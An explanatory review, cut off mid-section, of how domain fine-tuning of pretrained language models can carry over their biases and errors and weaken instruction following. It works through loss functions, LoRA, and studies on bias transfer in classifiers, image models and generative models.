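# What domain fine-tuning carries over from a pretrained language model, and how it weakens instruction following

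## How a pretrained model is adapted to a domain

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it on a huge general corpus of web pages, code and papers. Organisations in medicine, law and finance often train the finished model further on text from their own field, which is called domain adaptation. This usually improves the model's work in that field, but it has two side effects. The original model's social biases, reasoning biases and factual errors can survive the further training (inheritance). The model can also lose some of its earlier ability to follow instructions, or its tendency to refuse harmful requests (forgetting).

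A hospital with years of clinical notes might want a model to draft discharge summaries and answer questions about a patient's history. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared 12 language models from such a hospital's perspective, on three tasks that use patient records. Smaller models pretrained on clinical text matched or beat much larger ones trained only on general text. General models have improved considerably since then, so the comparison may come out differently today, but there are still practical reasons to adapt a model. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) point to data protection rules, which push hospitals towards models small enough to run on their own machines. According to *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (2026), general corpora contain few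 patient records for privacy reasons, and they include internet text with biases, outdated information and wrong medical claims.

### From raw text to an assistant

The open model that the hospital downloads has usually been through several stages of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of them for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Next came a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens, chosen more carefully, and then a shorter stage on long documents. The result was a base model, which continues text but has not been separately trained as an assistant. For the 32-billion-parameter version, these stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, while everything after them took about 9 days. Hospitals start from somebody else's model because the early stages take so much computing.

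In pretraining the model sees a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and has to predict each token from those before it. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

A token that the model assigned probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this sum, and a token that it assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss contains no term for truth or fairness, so training also teaches the model to predict false sentences that are common on the web.

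Instruction tuning comes next, normally by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on pairs of a request $x$ and a good answer $y$:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

SFT uses the same loss, restricted to the answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out both objectives, which differ mainly in which tokens count. The model still reads the request, but the loss doesn't include its predictions of the request's tokens. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists the SFT objective in OLMo 2's training settings as cross-entropy (the loss above) on the assistant's tokens. If our hospital's training example has 3,000 tokens of notes and a 200-token summary, SFT trains the model to predict only the 200 summary tokens, while next-token training on the same material would use all 3,200.

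Preference tuning then teaches the model which of two answers people prefer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed DPO, which trains on prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected answer. It raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the earlier model as the reference point. DPO doesn't need the separate reward model or reinforcement learning that earlier preference tuning required.

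Many developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify, as the Olmo team did, but the order varies. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a flagship model whose developers ran reinforcement learning separately for five areas, combined the weights of the five resulting models, and then did a final round of SFT. Both teams also deliberately put instruction data into midtraining, so a recent base model may follow instructions better than one trained only on raw text, and results from older base models may not carry over.

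Instruction following is hard to measure because compliance with many instructions, such as to be funny, is a matter of taste. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction that a short program can check. For example, one prompt contains a question about who built the first artificial ice rink and an instruction to answer in fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word count, so a false answer of the right length passes. The strict score is the share of instructions, or of whole prompts, that the model satisfies as written. A looser score ignores some formatting marks and opening or closing remarks. GPT-4 satisfied 77% of prompts on the strict measure in 2023, and Ettinger and colleagues report an IFEval score of 93.8 for their flagship model. A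 lower IFEval score after domain training is a fair sign that the model follows formal constraints less well, but it is weak evidence about medical knowledge and no direct evidence about refusals.

### Two kinds of domain training, and LoRA

The hospital can now train on its notes in two ways. Continued pretraining applies $L_{\text{pre}}$ to the raw, unlabeled notes. SFT applies $L_{\text{SFT}}$ to prepared pairs, such as a patient's notes and the discharge summary a doctor wrote.

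*Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) gave "domain-adaptive pretraining" its name and its first broad test. Earlier studies had each tried a single field. This study continued the training of RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one, on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or product reviews, with between 2 and 8 billion tokens of each. It then fine-tuned the resulting models on eight classification tasks, two per field. The extra pretraining helped most in fields far from the original corpus. The score rose from 63.0 to 75.4 on classifying why a computer science paper cites another, but stayed at 93.9 on sorting news by topic. Training on an unrelated field usually left the model worse than no extra training, so the gain came from the relevance of the text and not merely the amount.

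Either kind of training can update every weight in the model, which is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze the original weights and train a small addition. Where the model multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ of size $d \times k$, LoRA uses

$$W + BA,$$

with $B$ of size $d \times r$, $A$ of size $r \times k$, and a rank $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. (In practice a constant scales the product $BA$.) $B$ starts at zero, so before the first training step the model behaves exactly as it did.

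In the 7B model of *K2-Horizon*, the matrix that forms the attention queries in each layer is 4,096 by 4,096, or 16,777,216 weights. With $r = 8$, the LoRA matrices $B$ and $A$ together have $8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$ weights, or 0.4% of that. Doing this in all 36 layers means training about 2.4 million weights in a model of 9 billion. LoRA also works on larger models. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) reports that an open model of 120 billion parameters, adapted to hospital notes with a small LoRA addition, clearly outperformed the same model given only a prompt.

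Fine-tuning can change the model's old behaviour even though the original weights $W$ are frozen, because the model uses $W + BA$ for every answer while the addition is in place. The hospital can subtract $BA$ to get its old model back.

### Three routes

One route is to continue pretraining a base model on the notes and do the instruction tuning afterwards, so that the domain text cannot undo it. The hospital then has to run the instruction and preference tuning itself, with data it may not have. It also needs a base model, which developers do not always publish. Ettinger and colleagues mention that Qwen 3 32B has no released base version. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* that the makers of the medical model MediPhi started from an instruction-tuned Phi-3.5 because no earlier version was available.

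Continuing the pretraining of an instruction-tuned model avoids that work. Doll and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models on about 5 billion words of German medical web text, passing through it twice. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average score on four German medical tests rose from 59.1% to 64.9%. Training on raw text had weakened the models' instruction following, so they merged each model with its original to recover it, and the merged Qwen model averaged 65.3%. They acknowledge that nobody has settled whether instruction tuning should come before or after training on domain text.

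*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, tracked eight instruction-tuned Qwen models through such training. A judging model's preference for the adapted answers reached 90% of its total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on medical questions took 3.5 billion to reach 90% of its gain. A hospital that judges its model by how medical it sounds could therefore stop training too early. The difference in timing fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), with only six models to compare, and the group treats it as a tendency.

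The approach that takes the least compute is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of an instruction-tuned model, often with LoRA. It suits tasks such as writing a discharge summary from a patient's notes, which *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) trained open models to do, using a LoRA variant that also compresses the frozen weights to save memory. *Controllable AI* (2026) states the common view that SFT mostly shapes how a model responds and adds little new capability. If that is right, a hospital that fine-tunes a model this way should expect good summaries but little new medical knowledge.

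*Baichuan-M1* (2025), a report on a Chinese medical model, gives a more pessimistic account. In preliminary experiments, further training of well-trained base models made it hard to improve their medical skill without reducing their general skill. The report presents training from scratch as one way to avoid this problem, though few hospitals could do that.

### Why a flaw can stay while a skill goes

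It may seem odd that the same training should be too weak to remove a bias and strong enough to damage instruction following. The loss function explains most of it. Suppose the hospital takes one small gradient step, with learning rate $\eta$, on a batch of notes. For any prompt $q$ outside the batch, the log-probability of an answer $a$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log P_\theta(a \mid q) \approx \eta \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(a \mid q),$$

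where the sum runs over the tokens of the notes. (For SFT it runs over the answer tokens only.) The dot product measures whether the weight change that makes the notes likelier also makes $a$ likelier. If it is near zero, the answer stays as it was. If it is negative, the answer becomes less likely. Whether $a$ is a good answer appears nowhere in the formula.

Fine-tuning corrects the starting model's errors only where the domain data contradicts them. Suppose $a$ is an outdated dose that the model learned from the web. If the notes repeatedly record the current dose in similar contexts, predicting $a$ raises the loss and training corrects the error, at least for text that resembles the notes. If the notes never mention the drug, they provide no training signal to correct the error. Tokens that the model already predicts well also provide almost no signal, because the gradient on the correct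 token's score is proportional to one minus its probability.

Let $a$ instead be an answer that keeps to fifty words because the user asked for fifty. Clinical notes contain no examples of this behaviour. The weights behind it also serve other purposes, so training on notes may shift them and make the model worse at keeping to a requested length. If the data contained such requests, this decline would raise the loss and later steps would correct it. Without them, the decline does not raise the loss, and later steps may make it worse. This argument shows only what can happen, and the size of the decline depends on the data, the learning rate and the length of training.

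Gururangan and colleagues recorded an early case of domain training making a model worse on general text. After training on biomedical papers, RoBERTa's loss on unseen biomedical text fell from 1.32 to 0.99, while its loss on text similar to its original corpus rose from 1.19 to 1.63. The probability it gave the typical hidden word therefore rose by about 39% in biomedical text and fell by about 36% in general text. RoBERTa never followed instructions, but the same mechanism weakens instruction following in models that do.

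The evidence for inheritance is more indirect. Tanwar and colleagues ran medical papers through three families of models and compared which internal units activated before and after fine-tuning. The activation patterns and the weights both changed little. Most of the original network was evidently still in use, so its flaws probably remained too. But similar weights are poor evidence about any single behaviour, because a small change in the weights can matter a lot. When the researchers removed the directions that fine-tuning had added, the average accuracy of a medical model built on Llama 3 fell from 72% to 25% on ten medical tests, whereas that of one built on Qwen2.5 fell only from 80% to 74%.

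### Inherited, amplified and introduced flaws

Suppose the hospital finds that its adapted model calls patients from one group "non-compliant" more often than others with the same history. It should test the starting model on the same cases. If the starting model shows a gap of about the same size, the flaw is inherited. If it shows a smaller gap, the adaptation has amplified the flaw, perhaps because the hospital's own doctors show the same bias in their writing. If it shows no gap, the adaptation introduced the flaw. Adaptation can also introduce less serious flaws. Doll and colleagues found that their adapted models had begun to mix languages and ramble.

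Cleaning the notes may help with a flaw that they introduced or amplified, but it will do little about one that carried over from the pretrained model.

Instruction tuning may have suppressed a biased answer in the starting model that its base model readily produced. If domain training weakens that suppression, the bias can return even though the notes don't contain it. If the hospital compared the fine-tuned model only with the starting model, it would wrongly conclude that domain training had introduced the bias. It would also have to test the base model, if the developers released one.

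## Whether social bias in the starting model predicts bias in the adapted model

A hospital choosing between several open models could test each for social bias before training any. That is worth the effort only if bias in the starting model (upstream bias) predicts bias in the adapted model (downstream bias). In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) gave the name "bias transfer hypothesis" to the claim that bias carries over in this way.

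In its strong form the hypothesis is causal: upstream bias produces downstream bias, so removing it from the starting model should remove at least some of it from the adapted one. To test this, researchers alter the starting model's bias, fine-tune the altered and unaltered versions on the same data, and compare the results. The weak form holds only that upstream bias predicts downstream bias, and a correlation is enough to test it. A correlation can appear without any causal link, because the same stereotypes occur in web text and in domain data. (Steed and colleagues also mention a "weaker version", but they mean something else by it, namely that the pretrained model mostly determines the downstream harms.)

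Most studies measure the correlation within a single model, checking whether the occupations or groups with the largest bias before adaptation still have the largest bias afterwards. This shows whether the pattern of bias persisted, but the hospital needs to know whether the less biased of two starting models will give it the less biased adapted model. Answering that requires a correlation across many models, which few studies have attempted.

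### Classifiers fine-tuned on labelled text

Steed and colleagues tested both forms on RoBERTa, the masked-word model that Gururangan and colleagues had used for domain-adaptive pretraining. Their first task was to predict a person's occupation from an online biography. The data had over 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations, with the pronouns deleted from the text. They measured downstream bias for an occupation $y$ as

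$$\text{TPB}_y = \frac{\text{TPR}_{y,\text{she}}}{\text{TPR}_{y,\text{he}}},$$

where TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of people in that occupation whom the classifier labels correctly. For surgeons the ratio is below one, so an employer who used the classifier would overlook more of the women. The second task was to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Here downstream bias was the classifier's tendency to flag harmless comments that mention one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

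RoBERTa can't classify anything before fine-tuning, so upstream bias needed other measures. For occupations, the researchers compared how probable RoBERTa finds sentences such as "she is a surgeon" and "he is a surgeon":

$$\text{PRB}_y = \log \frac{p_{y,\text{she}}}{\pi_{y,\text{she}}} - \log \frac{p_{y,\text{he}}}{\pi_{y,\text{he}}}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability with the occupation in place, and $\pi$ is the probability with the occupation masked. Using $\pi$ corrects for one pronoun being more common regardless of the occupation. For the identity terms, the score measures how negative RoBERTa's suggested words were when it completed sentences about people from each group.

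They then changed the upstream bias by adding random noise to the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input words), applying a debiasing algorithm to them, or replacing all the pretrained weights with random ones. Downstream bias hardly changed. However strongly they debiased the embeddings, the classifier remained about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". After fine-tuning, the network with random weights was less accurate than the pretrained model (80.4% against 86.3%), but the two models' biases across occupations correlated at 0.93. On toxic comments the correlation was 0.64. Adding noise or removing pretraining modestly reduced the median bias on that task, but not the largest biases, such as the one against "gay".

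In the unaltered model, upstream and downstream bias correlated at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms, but in a regression, the fine-tuning data explained most of this correlation. A 10% higher share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% higher TPR ratio, while a large reduction in upstream bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%. Upstream bias mattered more for toxic comments. An increase of one standard deviation in upstream bias was associated with 3.7% more false flags, compared with 6.3% more for a 10% rise in the prevalence of toxic mentions of a group.

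Steed and colleagues found that cleaning the fine-tuning data barely changed a pretrained model's pattern of bias. When they balanced the pronouns within each occupation, the new pattern had a correlation of 0.94 with the original. When they deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term, the correlation was 0.93 for the pretrained model but only 0.09 for a network without pretraining. The pretrained model still labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. It almost certainly learned that association in pretraining, since the fine-tuning data no longer included comments about gay people.

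Even the study that critics of the hypothesis cite most readily contains a clear case of inheritance, which fits the gradient argument about flaws that the domain data never contradicts. But when the fine-tuning data contains the stereotype, the classifier learns it from that data regardless of the starting model.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this with BERT, an older masked-word model of 110 million parameters. Changing the pretrained weights again had little effect on downstream bias, as did balancing the pronouns. They reasoned that other words in a biography still reveal the person's gender, so they looked for words whose embeddings were close to "he" or "she" and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. This reduced the pretrained model's bias for every occupation. The result is useful to anyone with a labelled dataset,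 but the paper's title is too strong, because deleting the identity terms from the toxic comments did not help pretrained BERT either. The abstract also reports a significant effect from slight changes in co-occurrence rates, which is hard to reconcile with the small effect of balancing the pronouns.

### Planted and natural biases in image models

The best-known evidence for the causal form comes from Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*. All of their experiments used image classifiers, so they bear on language models only by analogy. Their explanation is a version of the same gradient argument, which holds exactly in a linear classifier. If the classifier has weights $w$ and predicts $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, the gradient of its loss on a training example $(x_i, y_i)$ is

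$$\left(\sigma(w \cdot x_i) - y_i\right) x_i,$$

which is a multiple of $x_i$. Fine-tuning therefore cannot change the classifier's sensitivity to a feature $v$ that appears in none of the new examples ($v \cdot x_i = 0$ for all of them).

Deep networks are not linear, so the researchers checked whether something similar happens in them. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and trained a model on the result. They then fine-tuned it on other image collections that contained no yellow squares. Adding the square to test images turned more correct classifications into errors in the adapted model than in a model pretrained on clean ImageNet. The effect was weaker when fine-tuning updated all the weights instead of only the last layer. The number of dog photographs with the square made no consistent difference.

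Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by scattering yellow squares at random across the classes of the new data, so that the square did not predict the class. This worked when all the weights could change, but some of the bias remained when only the last layer could change.

More natural biases behaved in much the same way. One source model learned to tell old faces from young ones on photographs in which most of the men were old and most of the women were young. After fine-tuning only on women, half of them old and half young, it was still more likely to call a man old. When only the last layer was trained, the bias remained even if the target dataset was balanced for both age and gender. Biases that nobody had deliberately introduced also transferred. For example, models trained on ordinary ImageNet associate yellow circles with tennis balls. After these models were fine-tuned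 on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset with no tennis balls, adding a yellow circle to an image still skewed their predictions, but it did not affect models trained only on CIFAR-10 in this way.

The two studies mostly tested different situations, so these results conflict less with Steed and colleagues' findings than they appear to. The new images usually lacked the biased feature, while the biographies contained many words associated with gender. When Steed and colleagues deleted the identity terms, which made their data more like the image data, the pretrained bias persisted there too.

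The hospital still can't tell from these results which model to pick. *From Global to Local* (2025) comes closer to addressing that question, also using image models. It compared versions of CLIP, which links pictures to text, by attaching each one to the same language model and training only a small connecting network. Across 28 combinations of an upstream bias measure, a downstream bias measure and a protected attribute, no measure gave a consistently strong rank correlation between upstream and downstream scores. CLIP's weights were frozen, so whatever biases it had were still there, but the upstream scores were a poor guide to which finished systems would be more biased.

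### Generative models adapted by prompting

Two studies from Apple report much higher correlations in models that generate text. In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion) on WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. In a sentence like "The carpenter thanked the secretary because she had found the keys", the model has to decide who "she" is. In half the sentences, the grammar leaves the answer open.

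Selection bias here means the difference between how often the model picks an occupation when the pronoun is male and when it is female. For the upstream score, the model continued the text. For the downstream score, it answered a multiple-choice question, with or without a few worked examples in the prompt. The Pearson correlation between the two scores was at least 0.94 in every model. Adding an instruction to promote gender equality lowered the smaller Llama's average selection bias from 27.8% to 25.8%, and an instruction to embrace misogyny raised it to 32.8%. With such instructions, the correlations across all four models were still at least 0.92.

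In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) extended the work to prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning and to questions about characteristics other than gender. With step-by-step prompts, the correlation was at least 0.97, but it was not this high for every kind of bias. In question answering, the lowest correlation in any model was 0.99 for socioeconomic status, 0.98 for age, 0.79 for physical appearance, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

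The bias can also shrink while the correlation stays high. In the larger Llama, the average selection bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the model answered multiple-choice questions instead of continuing text, but the correlation was still 0.94 because the same occupations were biased in the same direction, only less strongly. (In both papers, the multiple-choice results for Mistral and the smaller Llama are identical to the second decimal place, so one set is probably a copying error.) Giving the smaller Llama 100 worked examples that contradicted the stereotypes, with more examples for the occupations where it was most biased, reduced its selection bias to 15.1%, with a correlation of 0.91.

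Sivakumar and colleagues tried several ways of debiasing the models through the prompt alone. Asking the smaller Llama to explain the stereotypes involved or to reconsider its answer made its selection bias slightly worse, at between 28% and 30%. Two other approaches worked better on that model. One poses the question with neutral placeholders before restoring the original words, and it cut selection bias to 5.7%. The other opens the prompt with a false statement that reverses a stereotype, for instance that all flutists are men, and it cut selection bias to 18.1%, or to 9.3% with "most" in place of "all". Neither worked consistently across models, as the correlations between upstream and prompted bias show:

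| Model | No debiasing | Neutral placeholders | Reversed stereotype ("all") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.94 | 0.88 | −0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.98 | 0.69 | −0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.56 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The negative values mean that the model now tends to go against the stereotypes it used to follow. A hospital would presumably want no bias in either direction.

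Prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the upstream and downstream scores in these experiments come from the same network answering two differently worded versions of the same problem. The correlations therefore do not by themselves show that a bias survives fine-tuning, and Sivakumar and colleagues explicitly make no causal claim. The title of the 2024 paper may mislead, since its "pre-trained" models had already been instruction-tuned.

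One comparison in the 2025 study does involve a change of weights. It covers the upstream bias of Mistral and Falcon before and after their developers' instruction tuning. Across occupations, the bias before tuning and the bias after it had a correlation of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon, while average selection bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon. The pattern of bias thus persisted through substantial training, though this training was general, not domain-specific. The instruction data may also have contained the same stereotypes. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) addresses this ambiguity by swapping instruction data between models.

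### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers adapted the models. Steed and colleagues gave RoBERTa a new, untrained final layer and many labelled examples, so the classifier could easily learn its biases from the labels. A prompted model gets no new layer and at most a hundred examples, so its output in unclear cases depends on the associations it already had. Training a hospital classifier on a large archive of coded records resembles Steed and colleagues' setup, while lightly fine-tuning an assistant on a few hundred discharge summaries is probably closer to prompting.

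The measures differ too. Steed and colleagues compared the likelihood of short template sentences with a classifier's error rates, and these may capture different things even when both carry the label "gender bias". Random error in either measure also pulls a correlation towards zero. If $R_u$ and $R_d$ are the reliabilities of the upstream and downstream measures (the share of their variation that isn't noise), then

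$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_u R_d}.$$

If two bias measures each have a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect relationship between the biases they measure would produce a correlation of only 0.5. The Apple researchers designed their selection bias metric to avoid this mismatch, and used it on the same sentences for both the starting and adapted models. That probably raises their correlations, because any oddity in the sentences about carpenters affects both scores. The correlation between a general bias benchmark and bias in a hospital task is likely to be well below 0.94.

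Mismatched measures cannot explain the causal result, though. The network without pretraining acquired nearly the same biases as the pretrained one, and that comparison used only the downstream measure.

The effect of model size is the hardest to judge because the studies also differ in architecture and method of adaptation. BERT and the version of RoBERTa that Steed and colleagues used have little more than 100 million parameters, while the prompted models have between 7 and 70 billion. Associations may be harder to change in larger models, but the Apple experiments show no sign of stronger transfer in them. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had a slightly lower correlation than the other three models when answering without examples.

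### Generative models after fine-tuning

One way to test whether bias carries over is to measure a generative model's bias before and after fine-tuning. In an early study of this kind, *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) traced an association between names and nationalities from pretrained models into fine-tuned summarisers, where it appeared as invented facts about the people in the text. They found that changing the fine-tuning data or method could reduce how often the models invented facts, but the types of bias stayed the same.

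Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through instruction tuning. They asked each version for short stories about workers in 15 occupations, without stating the worker's gender, and recorded which gender the model chose. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.3 times as high after SFT, 2.8 times after preference tuning and 3.1 times after reinforcement learning. The base model needed a differently worded prompt, so some of the first jump may be due to the wording. Carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women, so training shifted the overall level of the bias but left the base model's ranking of occupations largely in place. This is consistent with the high correlations Sivakumar and colleagues found.

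The fine-tuning data did not explain the shift. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in the SFT data, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. In Steed and colleagues' regressions, a simple count of pronouns accounted for most of the downstream bias in classifiers, but in a generative model such counts may not even predict the direction of the bias.

Small LoRA additions don't reliably close a gap between groups either. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a larger Mistral model to identify the gender of members of the European Parliament. On F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, the Llama model scored 75 for men and 20 for women, and the Mistral model scored 75 for men and 32 for women. Without a separate measure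 of bias in the starting models, these figures can't show how much of the gap the fine-tuned models inherited.

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of the causal form in generative models. The researchers asked three instruction-tuned models questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan, and compared the probabilities of "women" and "men". Llama 3.1 put 78% on the stereotyped answer and 22% on the other, a gap of 56 points. The researchers then trained the models to even out these probabilities, which cut the gap from 56 to 6 points in Llama, from 61 to 9 in Gemma 2 and from 42 to 3 in Phi-3. They then fine-tuned both the original and the debiased models with LoRA to predict employment, income or creditworthiness from descriptions of real people.

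The debiased models treated men and women more equally in 23 of 27 comparisons. The improvement was statistically significant for two of the three fairness measures (p = 0.019 for each), but not for the third, the gap in accuracy between men and women (p = 0.089). This supports the causal form, but most of the effects were small. Debiasing shrank Llama's upstream gap by about 90%, but the difference between the shares of men and women it predicted to have a high income only fell from 30.8 to 30.3 percentage points. On the credit data, the smallest of the three datasets, the equivalent difference rose from 5.0 to 11.8 points.

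Arzaghi and colleagues also tried freezing the language model and training only a simple classifier on its internal representations. In this setup, upstream debiasing reduced the accuracy gap between men and women on the employment data from 19.9 to 10.4 points for Gemma, and by about 3 points for each of the other two models. With LoRA, it changed the gap by at most 0.3 points. LoRA training without debiasing had already brought the gap to between 9 and 11 points in all three models, which left little for upstream debiasing to remove. The income data showed no such difference between the frozen models and LoRA.

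## Separating biases set in pretraining from biases that fine-tuning adds

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky fine-tuned two different pretrained models on the same two datasets to see whether the biases depended on the model or the data. This method, which they called cross-tuning, is a better test than comparing a model's biases before and after fine-tuning, which can't show whether the model kept them or learned them again from the new data.

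### Swapping instruction data between two models

They studied cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement that psychologists first described in people. They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each of which has a public instruction dataset. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, contains conversations between users and an assistant. T5's dataset, Flan, covers over 1,000 language tasks, written as single questions with answers.

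The researchers chose this pair because the published instruction-tuned versions had some opposite biases. One was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable it is instead of by its logic. On valid arguments, both pretrained models scored close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. After instruction tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Either the models or the datasets could have caused the difference.

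To find out, they used LoRA to train each model on each dataset, with Flan sampled down to about the size of Tulu-2. They ran every combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. They tested the resulting 12 models for 32 biases.

Most of the tests pair a neutral control prompt with a treatment prompt that adds something irrelevant. In a test of anchoring, for example, the control prompt asks a manager what share of some equipment to allocate to a new procedure. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. If the model answers $a_1$ to the control and $a_2$ to the treatment, its score is

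$$m = \frac{k\,(a_1 - a_2)}{\max(a_1, a_2)},$$

where $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the bias that people typically show. A model that answers 50% without the anchor and 70% with it scores 0.29. For 30 of the biases, the researchers averaged such scores over 1,000 test cases each. The other two biases, including belief bias, use a similar comparison of how often the model picks a particular answer.

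Each model's 32 averages form its bias vector. If pretraining determines the biases, models built on the same pretrained model should have similar vectors whichever instruction data they received. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score. For a single model it is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

where $a$ is the model's average distance to the other members of its group and $b$ is its average distance to the members of the other group. The average over all models is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 when the grouping explains nothing.

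Grouping the 12 models by pretrained model gave a statistically significant score of 0.104. Grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, which was not significant, and random groups averaged 0.014. The effect is clearer for belief bias, where swapping the instruction data hardly changed OLMo or T5. OLMo averaged −0.20 after training on Tulu-2 and −0.23 after training on Flan, while T5 averaged 0.08 and 0.10.

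### How much the cross-tuning result supports

A silhouette score of 0.104 is low. Two models with the same pretrained origin were on average only 11% closer to each other than two with different origins. For models that shared instruction data, the figure was 4%. A finer analysis, which used 6,000 scores per model, one for each scenario, gave silhouette scores of 0.066 for pretrained origin and 0.034 for instruction data, both significant. Instruction data therefore also affects a model's biases, but less than pretrained origin does.

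Bias scores also varied considerably by chance between training runs. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, although they were almost equally accurate on a general knowledge test. If our hospital measured bias after a single training run, it could easily mistake random variation for an effect of its data.

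Using LoRA may have tilted the comparison towards pretraining, since a limited update lets the instruction data change the model less. The LoRA models' average scores correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with those of the published models, whose developers had updated all the weights. For in-group bias, the published T5 model scored 0.90 and the LoRA versions averaged 0.19.

OLMo and T5 differ in more than their pretraining data. T5 is larger and has a separate network for reading the input, so grouping by pretrained model also groups by architecture and size. A replication with Llama 2 and Mistral largely avoids this problem because both are 7-billion-parameter models of similar design. It also avoids the LoRA problem because it used six public models that other groups had fine-tuned in full. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by pretrained model and 0.014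 when they were grouped by instruction data. The researchers report no significance for these figures, and six models are too few to expect any. They can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.1.

Both pretrained models had scored near zero on belief bias, so whatever carried over from them was not visible in their scores. Itzhak and colleagues infer a "latent bias" that instruction tuning brings out. If they are right, testing a base model will miss some of the biases it passes on.

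### When social bias appears

Social stereotypes, unlike belief bias, are visible in base models, so researchers can trace when in training they appear. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested over 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a stereotype, such as one describing Italy as full of lazy people and another describing it as full of diligent people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more probable, after adjusting for length. A model with no overall preference scores 50%.

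In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the bias score on CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,677 sentence pairs, rose fastest in the first 6.8% of pretraining. In a separate run with more frequent checkpoints, the score rose from 46% before training to 58% after 20,000 steps, while general language skill also improved. After pretraining, midtraining, SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning changed the overall score little, though some types of bias shifted slightly.

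The researchers suggest that a model learns stereotypes in the same way as it learns any other association between words. To check this, they measured how strongly the words in each pair go together in the pretraining text, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(u, v) = \log_2 \frac{P(u, v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}.$$

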